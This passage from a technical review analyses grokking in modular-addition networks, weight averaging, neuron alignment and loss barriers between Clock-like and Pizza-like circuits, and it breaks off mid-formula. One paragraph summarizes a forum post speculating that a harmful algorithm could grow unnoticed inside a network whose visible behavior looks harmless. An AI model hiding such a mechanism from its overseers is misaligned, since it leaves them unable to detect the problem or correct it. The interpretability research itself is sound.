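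He and colleagues' predictions about which representations win appear to conflict with the results on S5. In very wide networks trained on S4, higher-dimensional representations took up more neurons, which He and colleagues attribute to these representations having a larger share of the random starting weights. By that reasoning, the six-dimensional representation of S5 should have an advantage, yet none of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained used it. The studies are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues counted neurons while Chughtai and colleagues looked for representations that affected the logits. The S5 networks were also much narrower and trained with weight decay, which may favor representations that need fewer neurons.

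### What group composition adds to a test of loss barriers

In addition modulo a prime, relabeling the numbers can turn a circuit at one frequency into a circuit at another. Circuits for group composition can differ more. No relabeling turns the four-dimensional standard representation of S5 into a five-dimensional one, and their circuits need different numbers of neurons. Different random initializations alone produce such differences, so researchers can compare networks that use different representations without changing the training data or changing the architecture, as Zhong and colleagues did when they varied attention.

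Networks that use the same representation can still differ in the direction d, and a calculation with the S3 circuit suggests that this could create a barrier. Suppose one network gives the three positions the values 2, 0 and −2, while another gives them 0, 2 and −2. Both answer every input correctly. If we pair neurons with the same output weights and average the networks, the values become 1, 1 and −2, so the averaged network cannot distinguish positions 1 and 2. On every input, the right answer ties with a wrong one, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69.

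Adding a sign circuit to both networks would break the tie, because the two answers differ by one swap and so have opposite signs. Pairing the neurons differently might also avoid the tie.

Within two years, researchers described the same kind of network as multiplying matrices, testing membership of cosets, and summing over permuted vectors, which is a reason for caution about these labels. The measurements of individual neurons have held up better than the labels. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties reported by both earlier teams, including the networks that their own account could not explain. Comparing networks by their representations and subgroups would therefore depend less on which account is right.

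The accuracy guarantees could also help select networks whose circuits are well understood, but Wu and colleagues could not obtain useful guarantees for the loss.

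## What averaging the weights does to a modular addition circuit

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights with which a network with one hidden layer adds modulo p. The formulas are simple enough to calculate the effect of averaging without training anything. The averaging results below are an original calculation, and they are predictions about idealized networks, not measurements.

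### Gromov's solution

The network takes one-hot inputs, has no bias terms, and squares the input to each hidden neuron instead of applying ReLU. Its hidden neurons are the simple neurons that McCracken and colleagues later described. With w = 2πk/p, a neuron's input x and its output weight y for the answer c are

x = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

y = cos(wc + φ + ψ),

and the neuron adds yx² to the logit for c. Writing A for wa + φ and B for wb + ψ, the square is

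x² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Multiplying cos(A + B) by y gives ½cos w(a + b − c), which is half the Clock's logit, plus a wave that still contains the phases. All the other products contain phases too. If a network has many neurons at this frequency, with φ and ψ independent and spread evenly around the circle, the terms with phases cancel and only the Clock's logit remains. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) gives a shorter version of this derivation.

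Gromov's full solution uses every frequency, so the cosines add up to (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one. The sum for the right answer is therefore larger than the sum for each wrong answer by the same amount.

Trained networks resemble this solution, though researchers disagree about how closely. Gromov trained networks of this type with several methods and found that the output phase was usually close to φ + ψ. In a ReLU network where both inputs share the same weights, He and colleagues found evenly spread phases and nearly equal wave sizes. But Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) used Gromov's architecture and report in *Why Do You Grok?* that gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution.

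There is also a theoretical reason to expect such weights. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks of this form with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons (232 for p = 59). If such a network maximizes its margin (roughly, the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer, for weights of a given size), each neuron has a single frequency and obeys the phase rule, and the network uses every frequency.

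### Averaging two networks without alignment

Suppose that networks A and B both have Gromov's form and that their phases are unrelated. Averaging combines each neuron in A with the neuron stored at the same position in B. At the point λ on the straight path, the combined neuron adds

[(1 − λ)y_A + λy_B] · [(1 − λ)x_A + λx_B]²

to the logit for c. Multiplying this out gives (1 − λ)³y_A x_A² from A alone and λ³y_B x_B² from B alone. It also gives four kinds of mixed product: y_A x_B², y_B x_A², y_A x_A x_B and y_B x_A x_B. Each mixed product contains only one factor from one of the networks. That factor averages to zero over its phases, so the mixed products cancel in a wide network. If Z_A and Z_B are the logits of the two networks, the logits along the path are

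Z(λ) = (1 − λ)³Z_A + λ³Z_B.

The unwanted terms cancel exactly in a network built so that each of the four phases in a matched pair (two from A, two from B) takes the values 0°, 120° and 240°, with every combination occurring once. This construction uses 3⁴ = 81 neurons for each pair of frequencies.

At the midpoint, the logits are (Z_A + Z_B)/8. If the right answer leads by 20 in both networks, it leads by at least (20 + 20)/8 = 5 in the averaged network, which therefore still gets every sum right. Kiss and colleagues define an accuracy barrier by comparing the lowest accuracy on the path with the mean accuracy of the endpoints, so the barrier here is zero.

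The loss barrier is not zero. With p = 59 and all 58 wrong answers tied, the cross-entropy loss for a lead of m is ln(1 + 58e⁻ᵐ), which gives these values:

| Lead in each original | Loss of each original | Lead at the midpoint | Loss at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0026 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10 | 0.0026 |

All three pairs of networks have the same algorithm and frequencies, but their barriers range from 0.0026 to 1.75, depending on how confident the original networks are. These are the largest possible losses for a given lead of the correct answer over the closest wrong answer, because the loss is lower when some wrong answers trail by more.

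Multiplying the midpoint logits by 4 removes the barrier. The result is the average of Z_A and Z_B, and the cross-entropy of averaged logits is never higher than the average of the separate losses. *REPAIR* (2022) describes a related correction for practical networks that involves renormalizing the activations of the averaged network.

Ito and colleagues' rule for wide networks describes a similar shrinkage, with one factor of ½ per layer. Gromov's network has two layers of weights, but its overall factor is ⅛ rather than ¼ because the activation squares the first layer's ½.

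Gromov trained with squared error, where the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. Averaging two perfect networks gives one that outputs ¼ for the right answer, so its error is (¾)² ≈ 0.56, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. The average therefore also scores poorly on this measure, even though it answers every sum correctly.

In narrower networks, the mixed products do not fully cancel, and what remains acts as noise. A rough estimate of this noise assumes random phases and networks that use all frequencies. With 512 hidden neurons, the right answer's lead over a typical wrong answer is about 8 standard deviations of the noise in the original networks and 4.7 in their average. With 128 neurons, it is about 4 in the originals and 2.4 in the average, so the average would get many sums wrong. By this estimate, the average needs nearly three times as many neurons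 to be as reliable as the originals.

This difference may hurt trained networks more. Gromov found that training adjusts the phases within each network so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would with random phases. But nothing coordinates the phases of two separate runs, so a pair of narrow networks could have an accuracy barrier that disappears at larger widths.

### Aligning networks that share their frequencies

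Alignment can remove the barrier when both networks use the same frequencies. For two neurons at the same frequency whose phases differ by Δφ and Δψ, the weight-matching score is

(p/2)[cos Δφ + cos Δψ + cos(Δφ + Δψ)].

The score is highest when the phases agree. In a wide network, nearly every neuron in A has a close counterpart in B, so weight matching can pair nearly identical neurons, and averaging each pair gives almost the same neuron.

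The match does not have to be close. The average of two equal waves whose phases differ by Δ is a wave with the phase halfway between them, shrunk by cos(Δ/2). The Clock's part of the logit therefore shrinks by

cos(Δφ/2) · cos(Δψ/2) · cos((Δφ + Δψ)/2).

If both phases are off by 30° in the same direction, this factor is 0.81. A lead of 20 then falls to about 16, and the loss for p = 59 stays below 10⁻⁵. The factor averages ¼ over all possible mismatches, which agrees with the result for unaligned networks.

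The same method can compare networks that differ in the feature that Zhong and colleagues used to separate the Clock from the Pizza, namely whether the logits depend on a − b. Let every neuron in network P have equal phases, while the phases in network C are independent. Suppose that both networks use every frequency, with waves of equal size. Their logits at each frequency are

P: ½[1 + cos w(a − b)] cos w(a + b − c)

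C: ½cos w(a + b − c).

P's logits have the Pizza's weakness at opposite points, while C's have the Clock's form.

If a neuron in C has phases that differ by g, weight matching pairs it with a neuron in P whose phase lies halfway between them. Their input waves then differ by g/2, and their output waves agree. Averaging over all values of g gives the logits of the aligned midpoint:

½[0.82 + 0.57 cos w(a − b)] cos w(a + b − c).

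If the right answer in P leads the false peaks at 2a and 2b by 20, then on the same scale the right answer in C leads every rival by 40. After alignment, the smallest lead in the averaged network is 21, and the smallest anywhere on the path between P and C is about 18.5. This keeps the loss below 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the barrier is negligible. Without alignment, the smallest lead in the averaged network would be 7.5.

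Whether P and C use different algorithms depends on the level of description, as it does for the trained networks. But if a dependence on a − b is enough to make their algorithms different, then two networks with different algorithms can have practically no loss barrier between them.

### Aligning networks with no frequency in common

Waves with different frequencies have a dot product of zero over the p numbers. If A and B have no frequency in common, every pairing of their neurons therefore scores zero. All orderings of the neurons then leave the two networks equally far apart in weight space, so weight matching cannot distinguish between them.

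No order of the neurons gives a midpoint loss below that of (Z_A + Z_B)/8, so a better alignment method would not help. Adding r to a, s to b and r + s to every answer c changes neither the task nor the Clock's logits, which depend only on a + b − c. But when matched neurons have different frequencies, every mixed product changes with r and s and averages to zero over all the shifts. Because cross-entropy is convex, averaging the logits over the shifts cannot raise the loss over the full addition table. The averaged logits are (Z_A + Z_B)/8, so the original midpoint has a loss at least as high.

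The frequencies learned by two trained networks can illustrate how large the resulting barrier might be. The main transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 for p = 113. *Grokking on modular addition*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a network trained with the same modulus that learned 6, 21, 26, 34 and 44. Suppose that two of Gromov's networks each use one of these sets, with the same strength at every frequency.

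| Network | Smallest lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues' frequencies | 20 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| The Hugging Face run's frequencies | 21 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Average of the two | 6.0 | about 0.02 |

The average has a larger lead than the guaranteed minimum of about 5 because the wrong answers that score well at one set of frequencies tend to score worse at the other. Two networks that share all their frequencies don't get this benefit, so before alignment they can have a higher barrier than two networks that share none.

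When the networks share only some frequencies, alignment preserves the logits at the shared frequencies if both networks have similar numbers of neurons there. The logits at the other frequencies still shrink to one eighth. Each shared frequency adds to the correct answer's margin over the other answers, so the result lies between those for networks that share all their frequencies and networks that share none.

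In these idealized networks, the barrier that remains after alignment depends on which frequencies the networks share and how confident their predictions are. Alignment nearly eliminates the barrier between P and C, which have different logits but the same frequencies. No alignment can eliminate the barrier between the two networks with frequencies from trained runs, even though both add numbers with the Clock's formula.

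### How often two runs share frequencies

For p = 113 there are 56 possible frequencies, and 3,819,816 ways to choose five of them. If two runs each pick five at random, the chances of overlap are as follows:

| Frequencies in common | Number of possible second sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,349,060 | 61.5% |
| 1 | 1,249,500 | 32.7% |
| 2 | 208,250 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 12,750 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 255 | 0.007% |
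| 5 | 1 | 0.00003% |

Most pairs of networks with five frequencies would therefore share none, and almost no pair would have the same set. A smaller modulus makes overlap more likely. With p = 59 and four frequencies out of 29, about 53% of pairs would share none. The networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned every frequency, so any two of them would share all their frequencies.

The calculation assumes that every frequency is equally likely and that each run's frequencies are independent of the other runs'. The even spread of frequencies that McCracken and colleagues found in multilayer perceptrons supports the first assumption. The two runs modulo 113 on the Hugging Face page had the same settings, seed and training data, yet one learned five frequencies and the other four, which suggests that even a fixed random seed does not determine the frequencies. According to the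 page, tiny rounding variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic grew over 40,000 training steps and caused the difference.

### Relabeling the numbers

Networks with different frequencies can still be versions of one solution. If r is not a multiple of a prime p, multiplying every number by r modulo p permutes the numbers and preserves sums, because ra + rb = r(a + b). Relabeling both inputs and the answers of a correct network in this way gives another correct network with the same loss over the full table, but with each frequency k replaced by rk.

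For example, with p = 113 and r = 19, frequency 5 becomes 95. At whole numbers, a wave at frequency 95 takes the same values as a wave at frequency 113 − 95 = 18 with the sign of its phase reversed. Relabeling therefore turns a circuit at frequency 5 into one at frequency 18. Reordering the hidden neurons cannot do this, because it doesn't change which weight belongs to which number.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) uses related changes to solve other tasks. To add multiples of the inputs, such as 2a + 3b, it multiplies the frequencies of the input waves by 2 and 3. To multiply numbers modulo a prime p, it replaces each nonzero number with its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition modulo p − 1. It handles zero separately.

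Relabeling is a symmetry of the task, but it can change the network's function. Reordering neurons leaves every logit unchanged, whereas relabeling can change which wrong answers have logits close to the correct answer's. Relabeling also maps the training examples to different ones, so a network trained on part of the table may have a different training loss afterwards. The conjecture by Entezari and colleagues allows for neuron reordering but not for relabeling.

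Even with relabeling, two networks with several frequencies seldom match completely. A single multiplier r has to work for all the frequencies, and r and −r give the same set, so there are 56 different relabelings for p = 113. Each turns a given set of five frequencies into a different set, so the chance that one of them turns the first network's set into the second's is 56 in 3,819,816, or 1 in 68,211. Relabeling can always match at least one frequency, and can usually match two.

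### Nanda's comment on permutations

Nanda argued that neuron reordering cannot connect different frequencies in a comment under Nanda and Lieberum's post of August 15, 2022. A reader had asked about the "single basin hypothesis", the idea that all solutions lie in one low-loss region once neuron order is taken into account. Nanda called modular addition a clear disproof in this specific case. Nanda wrote that there is a solution for each of the 56 frequencies, and that going from cos(5x) to cos(18x) would require "significant non-linear shuffling around of parameters".

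The calculation supports part of this. No reordering turns waves at frequency 5 into waves at frequency 18, or even brings the two sets of weights closer together. But changing one frequency to the other is simpler than Nanda suggested, because it only requires relabeling the inputs and answers.

Distance in weight space doesn't guarantee a barrier either. Suppose A uses only frequency 5 and B uses only frequency 18, in the exact version with 81 neurons. In each network, the closest wrong answer trails the right one by only 0.0015 of the wave's strength, so a lead of 20 requires very large weights. Averaging reduces both waves to one eighth of their strength, but the closest wrong answer at one frequency is far behind at the other. The lead at the midpoint is therefore 92, more than four times the lead in either original network. Between the two networks, the lead dips to about 15, and the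 loss stays below 10⁻⁶ throughout.

So in Nanda's example, these idealized networks have almost no barrier even without alignment. The networks with five frequencies each have a small barrier. It does not affect accuracy, and rescaling the logits removes it. It still contradicts the strict form of the single basin hypothesis for such networks, but it would be weak evidence that they work differently.

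### ReLU, trained embeddings and attention

This calculation does not cover the transformers Nanda described. It depends on squaring, which produces a short list of products that cancel separately. With ReLU, the output of a neuron that receives two waves at once does not split up in this way. Gromov found that the same weights also solve the task at larger widths with other activation functions, including ReLU, but had no proof. Squaring worked in He and colleagues' trained network, but that does not show how two ReLU networks would average.

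A trained embedding table adds another set of weights to average. If the table feeds into a squared hidden layer and all the mixed products still cancel, the midpoint logits are (Z_A + Z_B)/32. A lead of 20 then falls to 1.25, and the loss for p = 59 can reach 2.87 instead of 0.33. The products may not cancel, because the two networks may also arrange their embeddings differently. Standard attention complicates the analysis further because attention weights depend on the inputs and change nonlinearly along the path.

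These gaps matter most for networks that use different frequencies. The theorem by Morwani and colleagues implies that squared networks with the largest possible margin use every frequency, so any two of them would use the same set. Mismatched sets are common in transformers, which use only a few frequencies each, and the predicted barrier heights are at best a rough guide for them.

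## Barriers and low-loss paths measured on algorithmic tasks

No published study appears to have measured the loss barrier between a Clock network and a Pizza network, or between two modular addition networks known to use different frequencies. Three papers come closest. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measured barriers between networks branched from one training run. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) measured barriers between transformers trained separately on a number theory problem. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) searched for low-loss paths of any shape between separately trained modular addition transformers.

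| Study | Networks compared | Path | Neurons aligned first | Circuits compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Wang | Branches of one run, on three tasks | Straight | No | No |
| Konda | 50 independent transformers that classify elliptic curves | Straight | No | Broad features only |
| Tian and colleagues | Independent transformers that add modulo 97 | Curved | No | No |

### Branches of a single training run

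Lin and Wang studied how a small disturbance during grokking affects the solution that training reaches. They used three tasks. In parity matching, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and determines whether they have the same parity. In sparse parity, it receives 50 bits and determines whether the sum of three particular bits is odd. The third task was addition modulo 67.

Once a network had fitted all its training examples, the researchers saved its complete state, changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored the old value and continued training. They repeated this from many points in each run, testing ten different changes to the weight decay at each point. The 70 runs produced 239,260 branches, of which 68,320 came from 16 modular addition runs.

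The disturbances were mild. In modular addition, the weight decay was normally 2.0 and was raised or lowered by at most 0.25. At the learning rate used, a change of 0.25 alone would make the weights about an eighth smaller or larger over the 500 epochs.

To measure a barrier, Lin and Wang took the undisturbed network and the branch at the point where each first reached 95% test accuracy. They applied the interpolated definition of the barrier to the test loss of 51 evenly spaced blends of the two networks.

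In parity matching, changing the weight decay early in training often produced a network separated by a loss barrier from the one trained without the change. The barrier fell towards zero as the change came later. At around the same stage, the effect on timing became orderly, with more weight decay bringing generalization forward and less delaying it. Sparse parity showed the same late decline in barriers. In modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the timing effects became orderly.

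The modular addition result is also the least affected by selection, because the researchers used the first 16 random seeds without screening them. The 30 parity-matching runs came from a pool of 1,000, of which only 105 showed a long enough plateau followed by a sharp enough rise. The 24 sparse-parity runs came from a pool of 508.

Lin and Wang conclude that disturbances later in training are less able to steer it towards a different solution, though they still change its speed. This conclusion treats a low barrier as a sign that two networks have reached the same solution. Lin and Wang could have checked this in modular addition by comparing the frequencies of the branch and the undisturbed network, but they analysed internal features only in four undisturbed parity-matching runs. The idealized networks in the previous section could have a low barrier without sharing a frequency, so the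 measured barriers do not show that the branches kept the same circuit.

The architecture also rules out part of the contrast between Clock and Pizza. The modular addition network passes both numbers through the same embedding table and projection, then adds the results before applying ReLU, so a simple neuron must have equal phases for a and b. Therefore, no branch could develop the independent phases that remove the Pizza's weakness at opposite points.

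The size of a barrier can depend heavily on whether loss is measured on training or test examples. Lin and Wang trained a different architecture to add modulo 97, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead of weight decay. They briefly changed the strength of the penalty by up to 75%, starting at different points in training. The barrier in test loss stayed close to zero for most starting points, while the barrier in training loss was clearly visible for earlier changes and fell for later ones.

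One possible reason is that the endpoints got up to 5% of the test examples wrong. Averaging tends to shrink the logits, which raises the loss on correct answers but lowers it on confident mistakes, so the two effects could offset each other on the test examples. There would be few mistakes on the training examples, so the second effect would be small there.

### Why branches of one run are an easy case

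Lin and Wang restored the optimizer and the random-number generator along with the weights, and trained on the full training set at every step. A branch with no change in weight decay would therefore reproduce the original run, apart from rounding, with no barrier between the two. The measured barriers show how much a small disturbance grows from that starting point.

Branches also avoid the problem of neuron order. Each neuron in the branch was identical to its counterpart in the undisturbed network until the change, so the two begin with the same frequency and phase. Frankle and colleagues found that sharing the first 3% of training was enough to remove the barrier between two small image classifiers. Lin and Wang's branches shared training at least until the network reached perfect training accuracy.

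By then, a modular addition network may already have settled on its frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for addition forms well before test accuracy rises, which would fit the low barriers that Lin and Wang saw early in these runs. But a shared start does not guarantee shared frequencies, since the two runs on the Hugging Face page had the same seed and still learned different numbers of frequencies because of rounding. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that small numerical differences can also determine whether a network with a given seed groks.

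Branches changed late in training may also stay closer to the original run because they have less time to drift away. Lin and Wang tested this explanation in three parity-matching runs by comparing disturbances only 500 epochs apart and following both branches for several thousand epochs. In a two-dimensional projection of the training steps, the earlier branches clearly deviated from the original run's path, while the later ones largely followed it. Lack of time is therefore an unlikely explanation for parity matching, but Lin and Wang did not make this comparison for modular addition.

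### Fifty transformers that classify elliptic curves

Konda's networks shared no training. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank describes how many rational solutions it has. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many. A curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, and one solution, together with a finite set of others, generates them all.

Konda trained 50 two-layer transformers from different seeds to distinguish curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1. The input for each curve was a list of 128 Frobenius traces. For most primes p, the trace a_p is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo p. The networks averaged 98.7% accuracy on rank 0 and 99.5% on rank 1.

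For each of the 1,225 pairs, Konda evaluated 21 blends without reordering any neurons and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line. These barriers are measured in accuracy, so their heights are not comparable with Lin and Wang's.

| Pair | Reported barrier | Lowest accuracy on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest barrier | 0.18 | 82% |
| Mean of all pairs | 0.556 | 44% |
| Largest barrier | 0.89 | 11% |

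The two ranks are about equally common in the data, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%. The blend with 11% accuracy still separates most rank 0 curves from rank 1 curves but swaps their labels, so reversing its answers would give 89%. At least some of these barriers therefore come from parts that work separately but not together after averaging.

Despite the barriers, the networks gave the same answer on 99.2% of the test curves on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. Much of this agreement follows from their accuracy. If two networks are each wrong on about 0.9% of the curves, they must agree on at least 98.2%, even if they share no errors. The average of 99.2% implies that roughly half of each network's errors also occur in the other network. This could be because the networks share an algorithm, or just because the same curves are hard for both.

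There is better evidence of similarity inside the networks. In the first layer, 198 of the 200 attention heads attended more to prime positions than to composite ones. This makes sense because the traces at composite positions follow from those at primes. In all 50 networks, a linear formula applied to the final internal representation could estimate a quantity that number theorists use to study rank, with an average R² of 0.94.

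Konda traced a detailed circuit in only one network, the one whose predictions were most typical of the group. Twenty of the 512 hidden neurons in its second layer were enough to predict rank well. The input weights of the most informative neuron closely matched a known formula, the Mestre–Nagao sum, which adds up the traces with weights proportional to (log p)/p. For large ranges of primes, number theorists expect the sum to be near ½ for rank 0 and −½ for rank 1. Konda reports that checks on the other networks found the same broad structure, but their circuits may still differ.

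Every pair of the 50 networks had a substantial barrier before alignment. Given the networks' common features, neuron order is a much more likely explanation for most of this effect than differences in algorithm. If an unaligned barrier meant a different algorithm, all 50 networks would have different algorithms. Konda attributes the barriers to neuron order and similar symmetries, and says the agreement in predictions strongly confirms this. But networks with different algorithms can also agree, so agreement alone cannot confirm it. The evidence does not include barriers measured after alignment.

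Konda also tried to map the networks so that the distance between any two matched the height of the barrier between them, but no low-dimensional map fitted the data well. Juneja and colleagues, by contrast, found clusters in text classifiers. Their models all started from the same pretrained weights and so had matching neuron orders. In Konda's networks, the arbitrary order of the neurons could have hidden any clusters.

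### Curved paths between independent addition networks

Tian and colleagues trained pairs of two-layer transformers from different starting weights to add modulo 97. This is the task and kind of network most relevant to the Clock. They connected each pair using a search method that Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues introduced in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2026), but did not study the straight path between the two networks.

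The method moves one layer of the first network a small step towards the second, without reordering neurons. Averaging unrelated weights makes them smaller, so the method rescales the layer to its original spread. It then trains the network to bring the loss back down, and repeats this hundreds of times before moving on to the next layer.

Along the resulting paths, the loss over the full addition table stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%, so at most 14 of the 9,409 sums were wrong at any point. Ten repetitions gave similar results. With retraining at every step, the first network could keep moving closer to the second without losing the ability to add.

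Tian and colleagues did not report which frequencies the paired networks used. If each network used only five of the 48 possible frequencies, two networks would be extremely unlikely to share the same five. The networks may have used more, because training included no weight decay, but at least some of the paths probably still connect networks with different sets of frequencies. Analyzing the networks along such a path could show whether one circuit fades while another grows, or whether the frequencies change in some other way.

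*Grokking Can Be Steered* offers indirect evidence about how much independent networks differ. It trained networks to add modulo 31 and found a correlation of 0.446 between the logits of networks with different seeds. Waves at different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full addition table. So if every network followed the Clock formula with equally strong frequencies, the correlation between two networks with the same number of frequencies would equal the fraction of frequencies they share. On that assumption, two networks typically share a little under half their frequencies. The overlap would be similar if each network used about seven of the 15 possible frequencies, chosen at random.

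Tian and colleagues conjecture that all networks of their architecture with a loss below 0.0015 on this task form one connected region. The successful searches support the conjecture but don't prove it. If it is true, finding a curved low-loss path between two networks would not help tell a Clock from a Pizza, because such a path would exist between any two accurate networks of the same architecture. Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza-like network with standard attention, which suggests that a single architecture can produce both kinds, though they used a different architecture from Tian and colleagues. For image classifiers, Lubana and colleagues had already found quadratic low-loss paths between networks that relied on different features.

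The earlier evidence for curved paths may be weaker than it seemed. According to the paper that introduced the search method, a bug in the training script of one popular curve-finding technique restricted it to networks that were already close together. In four attempts with another technique, the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a well-trained network.

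*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) aligned independently trained modular addition networks using a form of weight matching, then measured how much their weights overlapped. But its implementation changed the function of the reordered networks, as the paper acknowledges, so the alignment cannot support conclusions about neuron order. Weight overlap also doesn't measure the height of a loss barrier.

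### Training as a low-loss path

A network's weights also form a path during training. In grokking, this path begins near a network that has memorized its training examples and ends at one that uses a general algorithm. The mechanisms of these two networks differ more clearly than those of a Clock and a Pizza.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three stages. During memorization, the network fits the training pairs without using the frequencies that its final circuit will use. During circuit formation, the waves for addition grow stronger and the network relies less on memorization, while the training loss stays nearly flat and the test loss stays high. During cleanup, weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution, and the test loss drops.

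Two extra losses track these changes. The restricted loss keeps only the parts of the logits at the circuit's main frequencies, so it falls as the circuit improves. The excluded loss removes those parts and measures how well the rest of the network fits the training pairs. It rises when the network stops depending on memorization.

In a run by Tian and colleagues, training connected a network that could not generalize to one that could, along a path of low training loss. The network reached perfect training accuracy after about 1,000 epochs, when its training loss was around 0.002. Apart from oscillations, the loss then fell to around 0.0002 by the time accuracy on the half of the table not used for training approached 99%.

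Training may not reach a good solution even if one exists. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues divided the table so that a + b and b + a always fell in the same half. A network with a general algorithm would have low loss on either half. But in ten runs with the same settings as before, accuracy on the held-out half stayed low.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) aimed to show that a network can change in this way with almost no change in training loss. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31, and chose the window from update 4,500 to 12,000 before starting the runs. Within this window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to at least 90%.

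The share of variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depends only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even in a squared network with the largest possible margin, this share is only 0.4, because squaring also produces other waves. When the researchers fitted a new output layer to the training pairs alone, it reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The hidden neurons had therefore become useful for addition well before the existing output layer made good use of them.

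A flat loss can still be high. In one of the paper's theorems, the training loss stays within 0.0201 of ln p, the loss from giving every answer the same probability, even though the network answers every training pair correctly. Another theorem covers flat losses arbitrarily close to zero. The experiments and theorems use an unusual optimizer that takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which helps keep the weights moving. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan show that a path this flat is possible, but ordinary training may not produce one.

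All these paths have low loss only on the training data. A network that has memorized part of the addition table has a high loss on the full table, so the full-table loss along the same path starts high and falls. Whether training crosses a barrier-free region therefore depends on which examples are used to compute the loss.

These results also don't give the loss along the straight line between a memorizing network and the same network after it has generalized. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi et al., 2025) reports that grokking follows an approximately straight path, but it measures distance with the Fisher information metric, which reflects how much a change in the weights alters the network's output probabilities. A path that is straight by this measure can still be curved in weight space.

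### Whether basins correspond to algorithms

A basin is, loosely, a region of weight space with low loss, surrounded by higher loss. The LessWrong forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* uses grokking to argue against the idea that each algorithm has its own basin. Under that idea, a network would first settle into a basin for memorization, drift along the bottom, and eventually happen to enter another basin for the general algorithm.

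According to the post, Nanda and colleagues found that the general circuit develops from near the start of training. While memorization accounts for nearly all of the fall in loss, training also gradually builds the circuit for addition in the same weights. The post suggests thinking of two basins added together, where training descends both but an observer notices only the wider one. Its speculative lesson for AI alignment is that a harmful algorithm could develop unnoticed inside a network whose visible behavior comes from a harmless one. The post adds that the same pattern may not occur in large language models, because they have far less spare capacity than networks that grok.

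One commenter asked how this fits with papers by Lubana and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues. Another saw little conflict, because Lubana and colleagues allow low-loss paths between different mechanisms and connect barriers to mechanisms only for straight paths. A third read the papers as showing that two models share a basin exactly when they generalize in similar ways. Someone replied that the experiments support this only for parts of a basin connected by straight lines. Someone also questioned how much one can learn about training from straight lines, since training seldom follows one.

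The commenter who raises the most detailed objection uses a stricter definition of a basin, in which all points must be related by internal symmetries and share the same intermediate representations. By this definition, the network enters a different basin every time training adds or removes a piece of circuitry, and it may pass through dozens before it generalizes. A network that combines memorization with part of the addition circuit is therefore in its own basin rather than in two at once.

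That definition makes basins correspond to algorithms, so measuring loss cannot test whether they do. The commenter also describes the basins as parts of a mostly connected region of zero training loss. Moving between them need not involve a barrier, so the strict definition does little to help predict where barriers will occur.

The post's claims about visible basins are better supported, at least for training loss. The measured runs show that one continuous stretch of low loss can contain both networks that memorize and networks that use a general algorithm. But this does not contradict the conjecture by Lubana and colleagues, which concerns only straight paths.

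Grokking also makes it harder to say which mechanism a network uses partway through training. During circuit formation, a network still memorizes some of its answers even though the addition circuit already exists in its weights. The networks that Lin and Wang compared had only just reached 95% test accuracy, so they may still have relied partly on memorization. That could cause a barrier between two of them even if their addition circuits were the same.

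## Barriers that do not come from a different algorithm

Permutation alignment removes one harmless cause of a loss barrier, the arbitrary order of the neurons. A barrier that remains can have causes other than a difference in algorithm. Two transformers may represent the same information in different bases, and narrow networks may have no good pairing of neurons. Averaging also weakens the networks' internal signals, and the search for an alignment can miss the best one.

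### Changes of basis in a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each input position, called the residual stream. The embedding table supplies the first values. Attention heads and hidden layers read from the stream and add their results to it, and the output layer reads the final values. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the stream has 128 values per position, and no normalization layers rescale it.

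Write the values at one position as a row vector x, and let S be any invertible matrix of matching size. We can then change the weights as follows:

- The embedding table E, and any position vectors added to it, become ES.
- Every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes S⁻¹W.
- Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes WS.

The residual stream now holds xS instead of x. Each reading matrix, now S⁻¹W instead of W, computes (xS)(S⁻¹W) = xW, so every head and neuron gets the same input as before. The network's function is unchanged, although almost all its weights may be different.

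Averaging the original and transformed networks can destroy that function. At the midpoint, the product of the embedding table and a reading matrix changes from EW to

¼E(2I + S + S⁻¹)W,

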